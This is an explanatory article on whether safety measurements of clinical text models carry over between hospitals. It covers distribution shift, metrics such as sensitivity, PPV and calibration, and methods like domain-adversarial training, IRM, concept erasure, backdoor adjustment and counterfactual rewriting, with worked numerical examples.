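# Transferring safety properties of clinical language models across hospitals

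## What a safety claim about a clinical text model says, and why it is tied to a hospital

A clinical text model is a program that reads or writes the free text in health records, such as triage comments, daily progress notes, discharge summaries and clinic letters. The term covers both simple programs that count words or apply hand-written rules and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Hospitals and researchers use these models to extract information that clinicians write down but never enter in the record's coded fields.

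Developers usually build and test a clinical text model on notes from one hospital or a handful. Other hospitals that want to use it have different notes, patients and record systems, so a low rate of missed cases at the original hospital may not predict the rate at the next one. Some methods try to address this by removing information about which hospital a note came from. For instance, domain-adversarial training trains a model to do its task while preventing a second network from identifying the note's hospital. Whether a hospital using such a method could rely on another hospital's safety tests depends first on what those tests established.

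### What the models do

Clinical text models have different uses, and what can go wrong differs between them. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian system that flags self-harm in the notes nurses write at emergency triage, where diagnosis codes miss most cases. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) used 46 older LLMs, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, to label 380 notes for whether each of 29 conditions was present. A hospital that wants to share notes for research must first remove names, dates and record numbers, which is called de-identification. Laparra, Mascio and colleagues (2021) note in *A Review of Recent Work in Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation* that researchers have public test data for this task.

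Other models make predictions. Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems*, mention forecasts of which patients will return to hospital, and suggest that a note of an inpatient's fall could trigger an alert to stop sedatives. Some models also generate text. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports a test at a Swiss hospital of LLMs that condense a patient's record into a discharge note. A missed fall, a name left in a shared file and an invented drug in a summary are different harms, and a single accuracy figure doesn't describe them all well.

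### How the same finding reads at two hospitals

Take an invented patient, a woman of 78 who falls at home and hits her head. A nurse at Hospital A types:

> 78F fall @ home 0600, HS, nil LOC. On apix. GCS 15. PHx AF.

"HS" is a head strike, "nil LOC" means that she did not lose consciousness, "apix" is the blood thinner apixaban, a GCS of 15 is full alertness, and "PHx AF" is a history of atrial fibrillation. At Hospital B a junior doctor fills in a template:

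> HISTORY OF PRESENT ILLNESS: The patient is a 78-year-old woman who lost her footing at home this morning and struck her head. She denies losing consciousness. CURRENT MEDICATIONS: apixaban 5 mg twice daily. FALL RISK SCREEN: completed.

Suppose a word-counting model learned at Hospital A that the word "fall" in a note almost always means the patient fell. At Hospital B, the template prints "FALL RISK SCREEN" on every patient's note, so the model flags everyone. If an engineer deletes that heading, the model misses a patient whose doctor wrote "lost her footing" instead of "fall". The heading is a source-specific feature, which is anything in a note that reveals which hospital the note came from.

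Record systems routinely add or restrict text in notes, in ways that differ between sites. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* reports that templates at two University of Washington hospitals automatically import medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results into the daily note. NYU Langone in New York had no standard templates before the project described in *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, and its system blocked doctors from carrying the previous day's inpatient note forward. *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template* describes a family medicine clinic whose software inserts a block of health-maintenance text whenever the visit carries the diagnosis "annual physical examination". A model trained to recognise check-ups from that clinic's notes could do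 very well by detecting the block, but this would not help it at sites that don't use the same text.

Section headings in clinical notes vary widely between record systems. Moon, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing document section heterogeneity across multiple electronic health record systems*, took passages that mention heart failure from three record systems and matched their headings to those of a fourth. "Assessment and Plan" alone had 23 counterparts, including "A/P", "Plans" and "A". The two people who did the matching agreed on about 78% of headings with a full counterpart, so some of the difficulty lies in the notes themselves, and a careful human could not resolve it either.

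The text a model receives also depends on who writes the notes. In one American intensive care unit, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, found that notes by residents (doctors in training) ran to a median of 10,690 characters, half of it copied from elsewhere in the chart. Notes by senior attending doctors for the same patients ran to 1,922 characters, with 17% copied. A hospital that moved its note-writing from residents to attendings would therefore give a model very different text, even if medical care stayed the same. The type of note matters as well. Tamang and colleagues describe discharge summaries as mostly complete sentences under clear headings, while intensive care notes often contain long runs of numbers with nothing to distinguish a blood pressure from a ventilator setting.

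Patients differ too. In the notes that Mukherjee and colleagues used, 38.9% of patients at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center had a solid tumour without metastasis, compared with 16.0% at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Deficiency anaemia was less common at the Clinical Center, at 7.8% compared with 41.0%. But the first set consisted of admission histories and the second of discharge notes, and a medical student labelled one set while a radiology resident labelled the other. They labelled no notes in common, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the patients, the type of note or the labeller.

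Labels deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they can differ even when the clinical information is the same. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* cites an English comparison in which official statistics recorded far less self-harm than researchers did, although both used the same clinical information. Rozova and colleagues had their annotators count only current episodes, so a note that mentioned only past self-harm was labelled negative. Reviewers elsewhere could reasonably label that note positive, and a model that flagged it would then be scored as correct instead of wrong.

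### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers built a model on and the data it meets in use. Write X for the text of a note and Y for its label, say "fall" or "no fall". The notes at a hospital follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of text and label. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a shift as any change in that joint distribution, and gives a move to another site as an example. The distribution factors in two ways:

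P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Each kind of shift corresponds to a factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the text, P(X), differs between hospitals because Hospital B's doctors use different words, headings and templates. Much technical work also assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, so that a given text implies the same probability of the condition at both hospitals. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues for dropping this assumption, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, "fall at home" implies a higher probability of fracture at a hospital with frailer patients, and a model that predicts fractures cannot adjust for frailty if the notes do not record it.

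Under changed prevalence, or label shift, P(Y) differs between hospitals, but the notes for cases and for non-cases each read the same at both. For example, a geriatric hospital has more falls than a maternity hospital.

The third kind is changed meaning, where P(Y | X) differs because the same words or the same label now stand for something else. Moon and colleagues give the example of "heart failure", which most likely refers to the patient under "Past Medical History" and to a relative under "Family History". One heading they found in practice, "Past Medical/Family/Social/Surgical History", merges the two and so doesn't show which person is meant. A different labelling rule also changes P(Y | X), even when the text stays the same. When the relationship changes over time at one hospital, this is usually called concept drift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning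 Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients with milder illness stayed away and admissions shifted towards higher-risk patients.

These kinds overlap. If patient falls become less common and nothing else changes, Bayes' rule implies that P(X) and P(Y | X) change as well, since fewer notes contain language about falls and a borderline phrase is less likely to describe a real fall. A hospital can easily detect changed text by comparing sets of unlabelled notes, but a change in meaning may not show up in that comparison, so someone has to read and label notes to find it.

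### The parts of a safety claim

A safety property is a measurable aspect of a model's behaviour that is relevant to harm, such as its rate of missed cases. A safety claim states that the property meets some limit, and it needs enough detail for another person to check it. For the fall detector, a usable claim would be: "Between January and June 2026, among adult inpatients at Hospital A, the model flagged at least 80% of the notes that recorded a new fall, and nurses used the flags to review sedatives." This claim includes a property (the share of true cases flagged), a limit (80%), a use, a population, a site and a date. The next hospital tends to hear only that "the model is 80% sensitive", which omits the use, population, site and date.

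A safety claim should state what the model will be used for, because the use determines how much error is acceptable. Rozova and colleagues hold that their self-harm system would need near-perfect performance for clinical use. For counting cases across a region, misses and false alarms only need to balance, because they then roughly cancel in the total.

A limit on which patients a model covers can matter little at the hospital where the model was developed but exclude many patients elsewhere. The same system applies only to patients aged nine and over. This rule excluded 193 of about 729,000 visits at the city hospital that supplied the training notes, which has a children's hospital nearby. At a regional hospital, it excluded 45,120 of about 362,000 visits, or one in eight.

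The date of a safety claim matters because a hospital's notes can change even when it buys nothing new. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that outpatient notes at one academic centre grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56% between 2017 and 2022.

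### The main properties and how to measure them

| Safety property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a fixed threshold | True cases that the model flags, divided by all true cases |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | True cases among the flagged notes, divided by all flagged notes |
| Calibration | Among notes with a predicted probability near some value, the share that are true cases, compared with that value |
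| Gaps between patient groups | Sensitivity, or another measure, in one group minus the same measure in another |
| Abstention when unsure | Share of notes on which the model gives no answer, together with the error rate on the rest |
| Leaked identifiers | Identifying details that remain in the text, divided by all those in the original |
| Omissions and fabrications | Important facts missing from a generated document, and statements in it that the chart does not support |

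Most models that flag notes produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The safety claim assumes a fixed threshold, so testers who retune it at a new hospital have tested a different system from the one in the original claim.

Research papers often report metrics that don't depend on a choice of threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PR AUC summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, and random guessing gives a value close to the prevalence. PR AUC is more informative for rare conditions, because many easy negatives can keep ROC AUC high even when most flags are false. Both metrics describe how well a model ranks notes, but neither gives the number of cases missed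 at the one threshold a nurse works with.

A measure of abstention needs to include both how often a model abstains and how well it does on the questions it answers. Mukherjee and colleagues left unanswered questions out of their main results, and one older model, Qwen 1 14B, gave no usable answer to 65% of the questions. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity) was 58.7% on the rest, but counting the missing answers as mistakes lowered it to 5.4%. The missing answers were refusals and garbled outputs rather than deliberate abstentions, but the arithmetic would be the same for a model that abstained when unsure.

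The safety of generated text is hard to measure reliably. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* reports, citing earlier work, that LLM-written notes can omit clinically important details and include invented ones, but the physicians who rated the drafts in the Swiss discharge-note study agreed poorly with one another. Checking a summary against the chart is also imperfect, because the summary may accurately repeat an error in the chart. Grattan and colleagues checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against orders, drug records and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes.

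Averages over many findings can also hide a difference in performance on the most important one. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, LLMs performed about equally well overall on two sets of notes, but one model's sensitivity for suicidal ideation was 1.00 on one set and 0.80 on the other.

### A worked example: the same model at two prevalences

Suppose the fall detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, meaning it flags 80% of the notes that record a fall and correctly leaves 98% of the others unflagged. Hospitals A and B each run it on 10,000 notes. At Hospital A, 10% of the notes record a fall, compared with only 2% at Hospital B.

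| Among 10,000 notes | Hospital A, 10% prevalence | Hospital B, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 800 | 160 |
| False alarms | 180 | 196 |
| PPV | 800 / 980 = 0.82 | 160 / 356 = 0.45 |

The model has not changed, and it still catches four falls in five. But at Hospital A a nurse who follows up a flag finds a real fall about four times in five, and at Hospital B less than half the time. Writing π for the prevalence, the general formula is:

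PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

To get back to a PPV of 0.82 at the same sensitivity, Hospital B would need a specificity of about 0.996, which means removing four out of five false alarms.

Calibration also fails at Hospital B. If the model was well calibrated at Hospital A, a note with a predicted probability of 0.50 has a true probability of only about 0.16 at Hospital B, because the lower prevalence divides the odds by more than five. Label shift alone is therefore enough to make the claims about PPV and calibration fail, while the claim about sensitivity still holds.

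When a model moves between real hospitals, the text usually changes along with the prevalence. In *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017) had separate teams in Utah and Pittsburgh write rule-based programs to extract 70 findings relevant to influenza, then ran each program on 200 test notes from each health system. In Pittsburgh, the Utah program's PPV rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, while its sensitivity dropped from 0.71 to 0.53, which is the reverse of the pattern in the example. The Pittsburgh program lost much less in Utah, where its sensitivity fell from 0.73 to 0.67 and its PPV from 0.80 to 0.79. The tools are old and the study covers only two health systems, but it would have been hard to guess from the home results which program would do much worse at the other site, or on which measure.

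A hospital that is offered a model with a good record elsewhere therefore has to find out which parts of the safety claim still hold at its own site, and how it could check.

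## How methods that remove hospital-specific features work

An engineer who knows that Hospital B prints "FALL RISK SCREEN" on every note can delete that heading before the fall detector reads the note. But notes from two hospitals differ in many small ways, and nobody can list them all in advance. The methods below rely on the training procedure to find most of these differences. Many of these methods work on a note's encoding, the list of numbers a neural network turns the text into before it makes a prediction. If the encoding contains no information about the hospital, the part of the model that makes predictions has no hospital-specific features to use.

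### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) described the method that gives this family its name. A "domain" is a source of data, in this case a hospital. The network has three parts. An encoder turns a note into an encoding h. A task head uses h to predict the label, such as "fall" or "no fall". A site head uses the same h to predict which hospital the note came from.

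Training adjusts the weights of a network to lower its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For both heads, the loss on a note is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the right answer. A right answer at 0.9 costs 0.11, and a right answer at 0.1 costs 2.30. The whole network then has one objective:

E = L_task − λ · L_site

L_task is the average task loss over the labelled notes. L_site adds the site head's average loss on one hospital's notes to its average loss on the other's. The encoder and the task head change so as to make E small, while the site head changes so as to make E large, which it can only do by lowering its own loss:

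min over encoder and task head, max over site head, of E

Because of the minus sign, the encoder lowers E by improving the task head's predictions and by worsening the site head's. The weight λ sets how much the second effect counts relative to the first. At λ = 0 the encoder trains as it would in an ordinary network, and as λ grows, training removes more information about the site, even where this reduces accuracy on the task.

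Standard training software only minimises, so the opposing aims need a workaround. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), working backwards from the heads to the encoder. Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the site head. This layer passes the encoding forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. In an earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies by −λ, so λ scales the gradient that reaches the encoder but not the site head's own updates.

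### One training step, with a note from each hospital

In the invented example of the 78-year-old who fell, a reviewer has labelled Hospital A's terse triage comment "fall", but Hospital B's templated note has no label. Suppose one number in the encoding, s, tends to be high for templated prose, and the site head gives s a weight of 2 when it estimates the probability that a note came from Hospital B.

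1. The encoder encodes both notes. The task head reads only Hospital A's, because there is no label to check the other against. It gives "fall" a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36.
2. The site head reads both encodings. It puts the probability of Hospital B at 0.2 for Hospital A's note and 0.9 for Hospital B's, so it leans the right way both times.
3. The gradient of the site loss with respect to s is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for Hospital A's note and −(1 − 0.9) × 2 = −0.2 for Hospital B's. Ordinary training would therefore lower s for the first note and raise it for the second, which makes the hospitals easier to tell apart. After the reversal the encoder's weights move the other way, and the two values of s come closer together.
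4. The site head learns from the gradient before the reversal, so it gets better at using whatever differences remain. The task gradient reaches the encoder with its sign intact and preserves the features that predict falls.

In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues used batches of 128 examples, half from the labelled source and half from the unlabelled target. They also raised λ gradually for the encoder, because the site head's signal is mostly noise early on:

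λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. The formula gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

After training, the engineer removes the site head and the reversal layer and deploys only the encoder and the task head. The deployed model neither takes the note's source hospital as an input nor predicts it.

λ is hard to choose without labels from Hospital B, because nobody can measure which value works best there. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues chose it by a method they call reverse validation. They trained a model with one value of λ and used it to label the target examples. They then trained a second model on the target examples with those predicted labels, and tested it on source examples whose real labels they had held out. They picked the λ that gave the lowest error on this test. Because the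 procedure uses no real labels from the target, it could be used to tune a model for Hospital B, but the model would still need to be tested there.

An engineer can also measure how much site information remains in the encodings. Ganin and colleagues train a fresh classifier to tell the two sources apart from the encodings, then compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error on held-out examples. An error of 0.5, no better than chance, gives 0, and an error of 0.05 gives 1.8. They need a fresh classifier because the original site head may have failed only because the encoder kept changing while the head was training.

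### Adapting to a known hospital or generalizing to an unknown one

The version above needs labelled notes from Hospital A and unlabelled notes from Hospital B. This is domain adaptation, which means fitting a model to one known new site with data from that site. Unlabelled notes are easier to obtain than labelled ones, but Hospital B still has to send its notes to the developer or run the training itself.

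Unlike domain adaptation, domain generalization uses no data from the target hospital (Zhou, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022, *Generalizing through Forgetting*). The developer trains on several hospitals and hopes the model will work at a hospital outside the training set. Domain-adversarial training can be used for either. For generalization, the site head predicts which training hospital an input came from, and all of the training hospitals can supply task labels.

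In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) used microscope images from four hospitals. The method freezes a large pretrained encoder and trains only a small projection on top of it, along with a disease head and a hospital head. A gradient reversal layer sits between the projection and the hospital head. The same design would suit a large text encoder that a hospital can run but can't afford to retrain.

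The choice between generalization and adaptation matters a good deal for a safety claim. Generalization produces one finished model, so Hospital B receives the same model that Hospital A tested. Adaptation changes the weights, so Hospital A's earlier measurements apply to a different model, and Hospital A would have to repeat them before using the adapted model itself.

### Choosing what to make equal

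Domain-adversarial training pushes a model towards an invariant representation, an encoding h whose distribution P(h) is the same at every site. But P(h) covers all notes, whether or not they record a fall, and in the earlier example falls made up 10% of notes at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B. If the encoding separates falls from non-falls well, P(h) should differ between the two hospitals.

Conditional adversaries address this by comparing notes that have the same label. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a variant, C-DANN, with one site head per class. For the fall detector, one site head would receive only notes that record falls and another only notes that don't, and the encoder would be trained so that neither could identify the hospital. This is meant to equalise P(h | Y), the distribution of encodings within each label, across hospitals.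 A third site head receives all the notes, reweighted to cancel the difference in prevalence. For example, to make each class half of the weighted total, each note that records a fall would have a weight of 5 at Hospital A and 25 at Hospital B.

C-DANN needs task labels from every hospital in training. It also needs the stable features, those that determine the label, to have the same distribution within each label at every hospital, a condition that *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) states formally. Falls on a geriatric ward and falls on a maternity ward may well differ too much to meet this condition. And if the prevalence of falls differs between hospitals, matching P(h | Y) doesn't make the joint distribution of encodings and labels the same, as *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) acknowledges.

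When the new hospital has no labels, the model's own predictions can stand in for them. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) feeds the site head every product of a number in the encoding and a predicted class probability. An encoding of (2, 1) with predictions of 0.9 for "fall" and 0.1 for "no fall" becomes (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). Averaging these products over a hospital's notes gives something close to a separate average encoding for each class, which placing the predictions next to the encoding would not. The method can also give less weight to notes on which the model is unsure, since a wrong prediction would group a note with the wrong class. In theory, a site head of unlimited capacity learns nothing new from the predictions, because they are computed from the encoding. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that in that case the method reduces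 to the plain version.

A second network isn't essential either. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, and a developer can add it to the loss as a penalty. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two encodings are:

MMD² = average k(A, A′) + average k(B, B′) − 2 × average k(A, B)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 between two notes from Hospital A, 0.7 between two from Hospital B, and 0.3 between one from each. MMD² is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 2(0.3) = 0.9. If training raises the cross-hospital similarity to 0.7 and leaves the others unchanged, MMD² falls to 0.1. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) add λ times this quantity, summed over several late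 layers of the network, to the ordinary task loss. Like domain-adversarial training, this method aims for an equal P(h) across hospitals and uses labelled notes from the old site and unlabelled notes from the new one. Its fixed formula is easier to optimise than a site head, but it does not learn which features distinguish the hospitals, and the result depends on the choice of kernel.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead looks for an encoding h for which the same task head is optimal at every training site (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019, *Invariant Risk Minimization*). For the usual losses, this means that a given encoding implies the same expected label at each of those sites. IRM therefore equalises P(Y | h), or at least its mean, and lets P(h) vary.

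The worked example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y and a consequence X₂. In a hospital, X₁ might be a patient's frailty, Y the severity of an injury and X₂ the length of the incident report.

- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1.

Suppose σ² is 10 at the first hospital and 20 at the second. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 at both hospitals. For X₂ alone, it is 0.952 at the first and 0.976 at the second. A model that uses both inputs needs weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ at the first hospital, and 0.05 and 0.95 at the second. Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone is optimal at both hospitals, so the requirement excludes X₂. A method that equalises P(h) would wrongly treat X₁, the real cause, as a source-specific feature because its spread differs between the hospitals.

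Checking that a task head is optimal at every site would take a full optimisation at each step, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a shortcut, IRMv1:

Sum over sites of [ loss at the site + λ · (slope of that loss in w, at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies the model's output and stays fixed at 1. If scaling the output up or down a little would reduce the loss at Hospital A, the model isn't optimal there and the penalty is positive. IRM needs labelled notes from at least two hospitals but no data from the new one. It assumes that a relationship that held at all the training hospitals will hold at the next. This assumption can fail if the training hospitals share a record system, because they can easily share a misleading template too.

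### Erasing directions and masking words

The methods so far train the encoder. Linear erasure takes a finished encoder and edits its output. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier, one that takes a weighted sum of the encoding's numbers, to predict the hospital. It then deletes the direction that the classifier relied on:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

Here u is that direction, scaled to length 1. With u = (0.6, 0.8), an encoding of (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08), whose weighted sum along u is zero. Another linear classifier may still identify the hospital using a different direction, so INLP repeats the step until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

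In a single calculation, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict the hospital. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average encoding is the same at every hospital. LEACE uses means and covariances to compute the edit that makes these averages equal while changing the encodings as little as possible on average. Both methods need notes labeled by hospital but don't need task labels, although the developer will usually refit the task head on the edited encodings.

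Linear erasure can miss nonlinear differences between hospitals. If some number in the encoding is +1 half the time and −1 half the time at Hospital A, but always 0 at Hospital B, its average is zero at both hospitals, so linear erasure doesn't change it. A task head with even one hidden layer could still use that number to identify the hospital.

Zhou and colleagues hide common symptom words during training because they worry that their model, which finds symptoms in notes, will memorise the words common at the source hospital and ignore the context. They rank the symptom phrases in the labelled source notes by frequency, take the top 200, and keep those that are a single word. They then hide each occurrence of these words with a probability of 80%, whether or not an annotator marked it as a symptom there. From "denies [hidden]", the model has to learn that a symptom probably follows "denies".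 They draw new masks on every pass through the data to avoid hiding any annotation permanently, but an occurrence still has about a one in ten chance of staying hidden through all ten passes (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Masking doesn't compare hospitals, so it needs labelled data from only one. For the same reason, it can't detect hospital-specific features that aren't on the list of features to mask. In Hospital A's notes, it would hide the word "fall" but leave the section headings, abbreviations and template layout.

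### Backdoor adjustment

An alternative to removing source-specific features is to give the model the source as an explicit input, so that it doesn't have to infer the source from the text. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) do this in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, for a classifier that detects drug abuse in the social history sections of notes. They had 2,528 sections from University of Washington (UW) pain patients (41.1% positive) and 1,877 from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records (19.8% positive). They think this gap probably comes from how researchers sampled the notes and not from the patients. A model trained on the pooled notes will still exploit the gap by treating signs of the source as evidence for the label, which they call confounding by provenance.

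The odds of a positive label are 0.411/0.589 = 0.70 at UW and 0.198/0.802 = 0.25 in MIMIC, so a classifier can benefit from learning which hospital the text came from. If UW's software printed a word in every section and that word never appeared in MIMIC, a logistic regression could use it to multiply the odds by 2.8, even though the word has nothing to do with drugs.

Backdoor adjustment adds two inputs to the regression, one for each source. The input for the note's own source is set to a value v, and the other is set to 0. Both these inputs and the printed word can explain the gap between the sources. Under the usual penalty on squared coefficients, a larger v shifts weight from the word to the source inputs, because they can explain the same gap with smaller coefficients. At v = 1, the printed word keeps a third of the weight it would need to explain the whole gap alone, and at v = 10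 it keeps about half of one percent. Ding and colleagues tried values of 1, 10 and 100.

At prediction time the model treats the source as unknown and averages over the possibilities:

P(y | x) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) · P(z)

P(z) is each source's share of the training notes, which comes to 0.57 for UW and 0.43 for MIMIC. Suppose that for some new note the regression gives a probability of 0.60 with the source set to UW and 0.35 with it set to MIMIC. The adjusted prediction is

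0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.35 = 0.49

and it would be 0.49 wherever the note came from. A plain model could have given two notes with the same clinical content quite different probabilities because one of them had UW's formatting.

The method needs labelled notes from at least two sources, with the source recorded, and nothing from the new hospital. In this form, it assumes that a source shifts every note's log-odds by the same amount, so "denies IV drug use" must carry the same weight in both sources. The sum has no term for a third hospital, so the model treats that hospital's notes as if they came from UW or MIMIC in the training proportions. The method also doesn't make new template wording there any more familiar to the model.

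### Counterfactual rewriting

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem inside one hospital. Patients with certain conditions tend to go to certain caregivers, so a model can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. The paper's method, CATO, estimates what each note would have looked like if another caregiver had written it, and trains the model on all the versions, each with the original label. If every patient's notes appear in every caregiver's style, the style no longer predicts the label.

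Asking an LLM to imitate a caregiver's notes risks adding false information. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. An LLM that naively imitated this caregiver's notes would make up readings for patients who had none. CATO therefore uses auxiliary data from the record, such as medications and laboratory results, to find comparable patients.

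The version for clinical notes borrows difference-in-differences from economics, which estimates an effect by comparing *changes* in two groups. Suppose Dr P wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary for patient 1. Patient 2 has similar medications and laboratory results and also had a progress note by Dr P, but Dr Q wrote the discharge summary. The method estimates what Dr P would have written in patient 2's discharge summary.

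estimated summary for patient 2 = patient 2's progress note + (patient 1's summary − patient 1's progress note)

The subtraction works because each note is encoded as a list of numbers. If patient 1's encoding goes from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.9), the change is (0.1, 0.6). Adding that change to the encoding of patient 2's progress note, (1.0, 0.2), gives (1.1, 0.8). A second version of CATO produces text instead, by showing an LLM notes from matched patients and prompting it to rewrite the original note in their style.

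CATO leans on several assumptions.

- **Constant effect.** For patients with matching auxiliary data, the change from progress note to discharge summary under a given caregiver is the same.
- **Strong ignorability.** Among such patients, who wrote the note is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. If a ward sends its frailest patients to Dr Q and frailty shows up in neither the medications nor the laboratory results, CATO will mistake frailty for style.
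- **Overlap.** Each caregiver has written notes about each kind of patient.
- **Stable styles.** Only the link between caregivers and conditions changes when the model goes into use.

The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with a move to another hospital, where all the caregivers are new. A model that ignores the differences between Dr P and Dr Q may also ignore some differences between hospitals, but CATO does not vary a heading that Hospital A's software prints for both doctors.

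Reweighting breaks the same link between label and caregiver with less work, since it requires no rewriting or matching. Each note gets the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), where y is its label and c is its caregiver. If 10% of notes record falls and Dr Q writes 20% of all notes, we would expect 2% to be in both groups by chance. If the actual figure is 6%, each of those notes gets a weight of 1/3. But when a caregiver has very few notes without falls, those few get most of that caregiver's total weight.

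### The methods side by side

| Method | Data needed from the new site | What it removes or equalises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training, for adaptation | Unlabelled notes | Differences in P(h) between the old site and the new one | Similar encodings mean the same label at both sites, and prevalence is similar |
| Domain-adversarial training, for generalization | None | Differences in P(h) among the training sites | As above, and the new site differs in the ways the training sites did |
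| C-DANN | None | Differences in P(h \| Y) among the training sites | Cases are alike across sites in the features that matter |
| Adversary that sees predictions | Unlabelled notes | Differences in encodings and predictions taken together | The model's predictions at the new site are mostly right |
| MMD penalty | Unlabelled notes | Differences in P(h), measured with a kernel | As for adversarial adaptation, with a kernel that picks up the relevant differences |
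| IRM | None | Features whose relation to the label varies among training sites | What was stable across the training sites stays stable |
| INLP and LEACE | None, or unlabelled notes to erase that site's own marks | Site information that a linear classifier can read | What a non-linear classifier could still read does no harm |
| Masking of frequent words | None | Reliance on words common at the source | Context carries over better than vocabulary |
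| Backdoor adjustment | None | Use of the source as a cue to the label | The source is recorded and shifts all notes alike |
| CATO | None | The link between a caregiver's style and the label | Auxiliary data explain who wrote what, and hospitals differ roughly as caregivers do |

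## What theory says these methods can and cannot guarantee

Every method for removing hospital-specific features assumes something about the new hospital. Mathematical results show what a hospital gains when the assumption holds and how badly a model can fail when it doesn't. Most of these results concern adaptation, where labels come only from Hospital A.

### The bound behind adversarial training

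The usual justification for domain-adversarial training is an inequality that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model in a given class, such as all linear classifiers on word counts:

error at B ≤ error at A + D + λ*

Error is the share of notes on which the model's yes-or-no answer is wrong.

D measures how much the hospitals differ for this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate at each hospital, and D is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of models. The HΔH-divergence is twice D. If two fall detectors disagree on 3% of notes at Hospital A and 15% at Hospital B, D is at least 0.12. At least one detector is wrong on each note where they disagree, and labels from Hospital A may not show which.

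λ* is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single model in the class can reach. It has nothing to do with the weight λ in the adversarial objective. If reviewers at Hospital B label past falls as positive and reviewers at Hospital A don't, λ* can be large, because no single model can satisfy both.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose D is 0.10 and our model is wrong on 4% of notes at Hospital A. Suppose also that the best joint model is wrong on 1% of notes at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B, so λ* is 0.03.

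1. At Hospital A the two models disagree on at most 4% + 1% = 5% of notes.
2. At Hospital B they disagree on at most 5% + 10% = 15%.
3. The best joint model is wrong on 2% there, so ours is wrong on at most 17%, which is 4% + 10% + 3%.

A developer can measure the error at Hospital A with the labels there, and can use unlabelled notes to estimate the divergence between the hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it with a site classifier, a calculation that Ganin and colleagues later used on encodings. λ* includes an error rate at Hospital B, so it cannot be calculated without labels from Hospital B.

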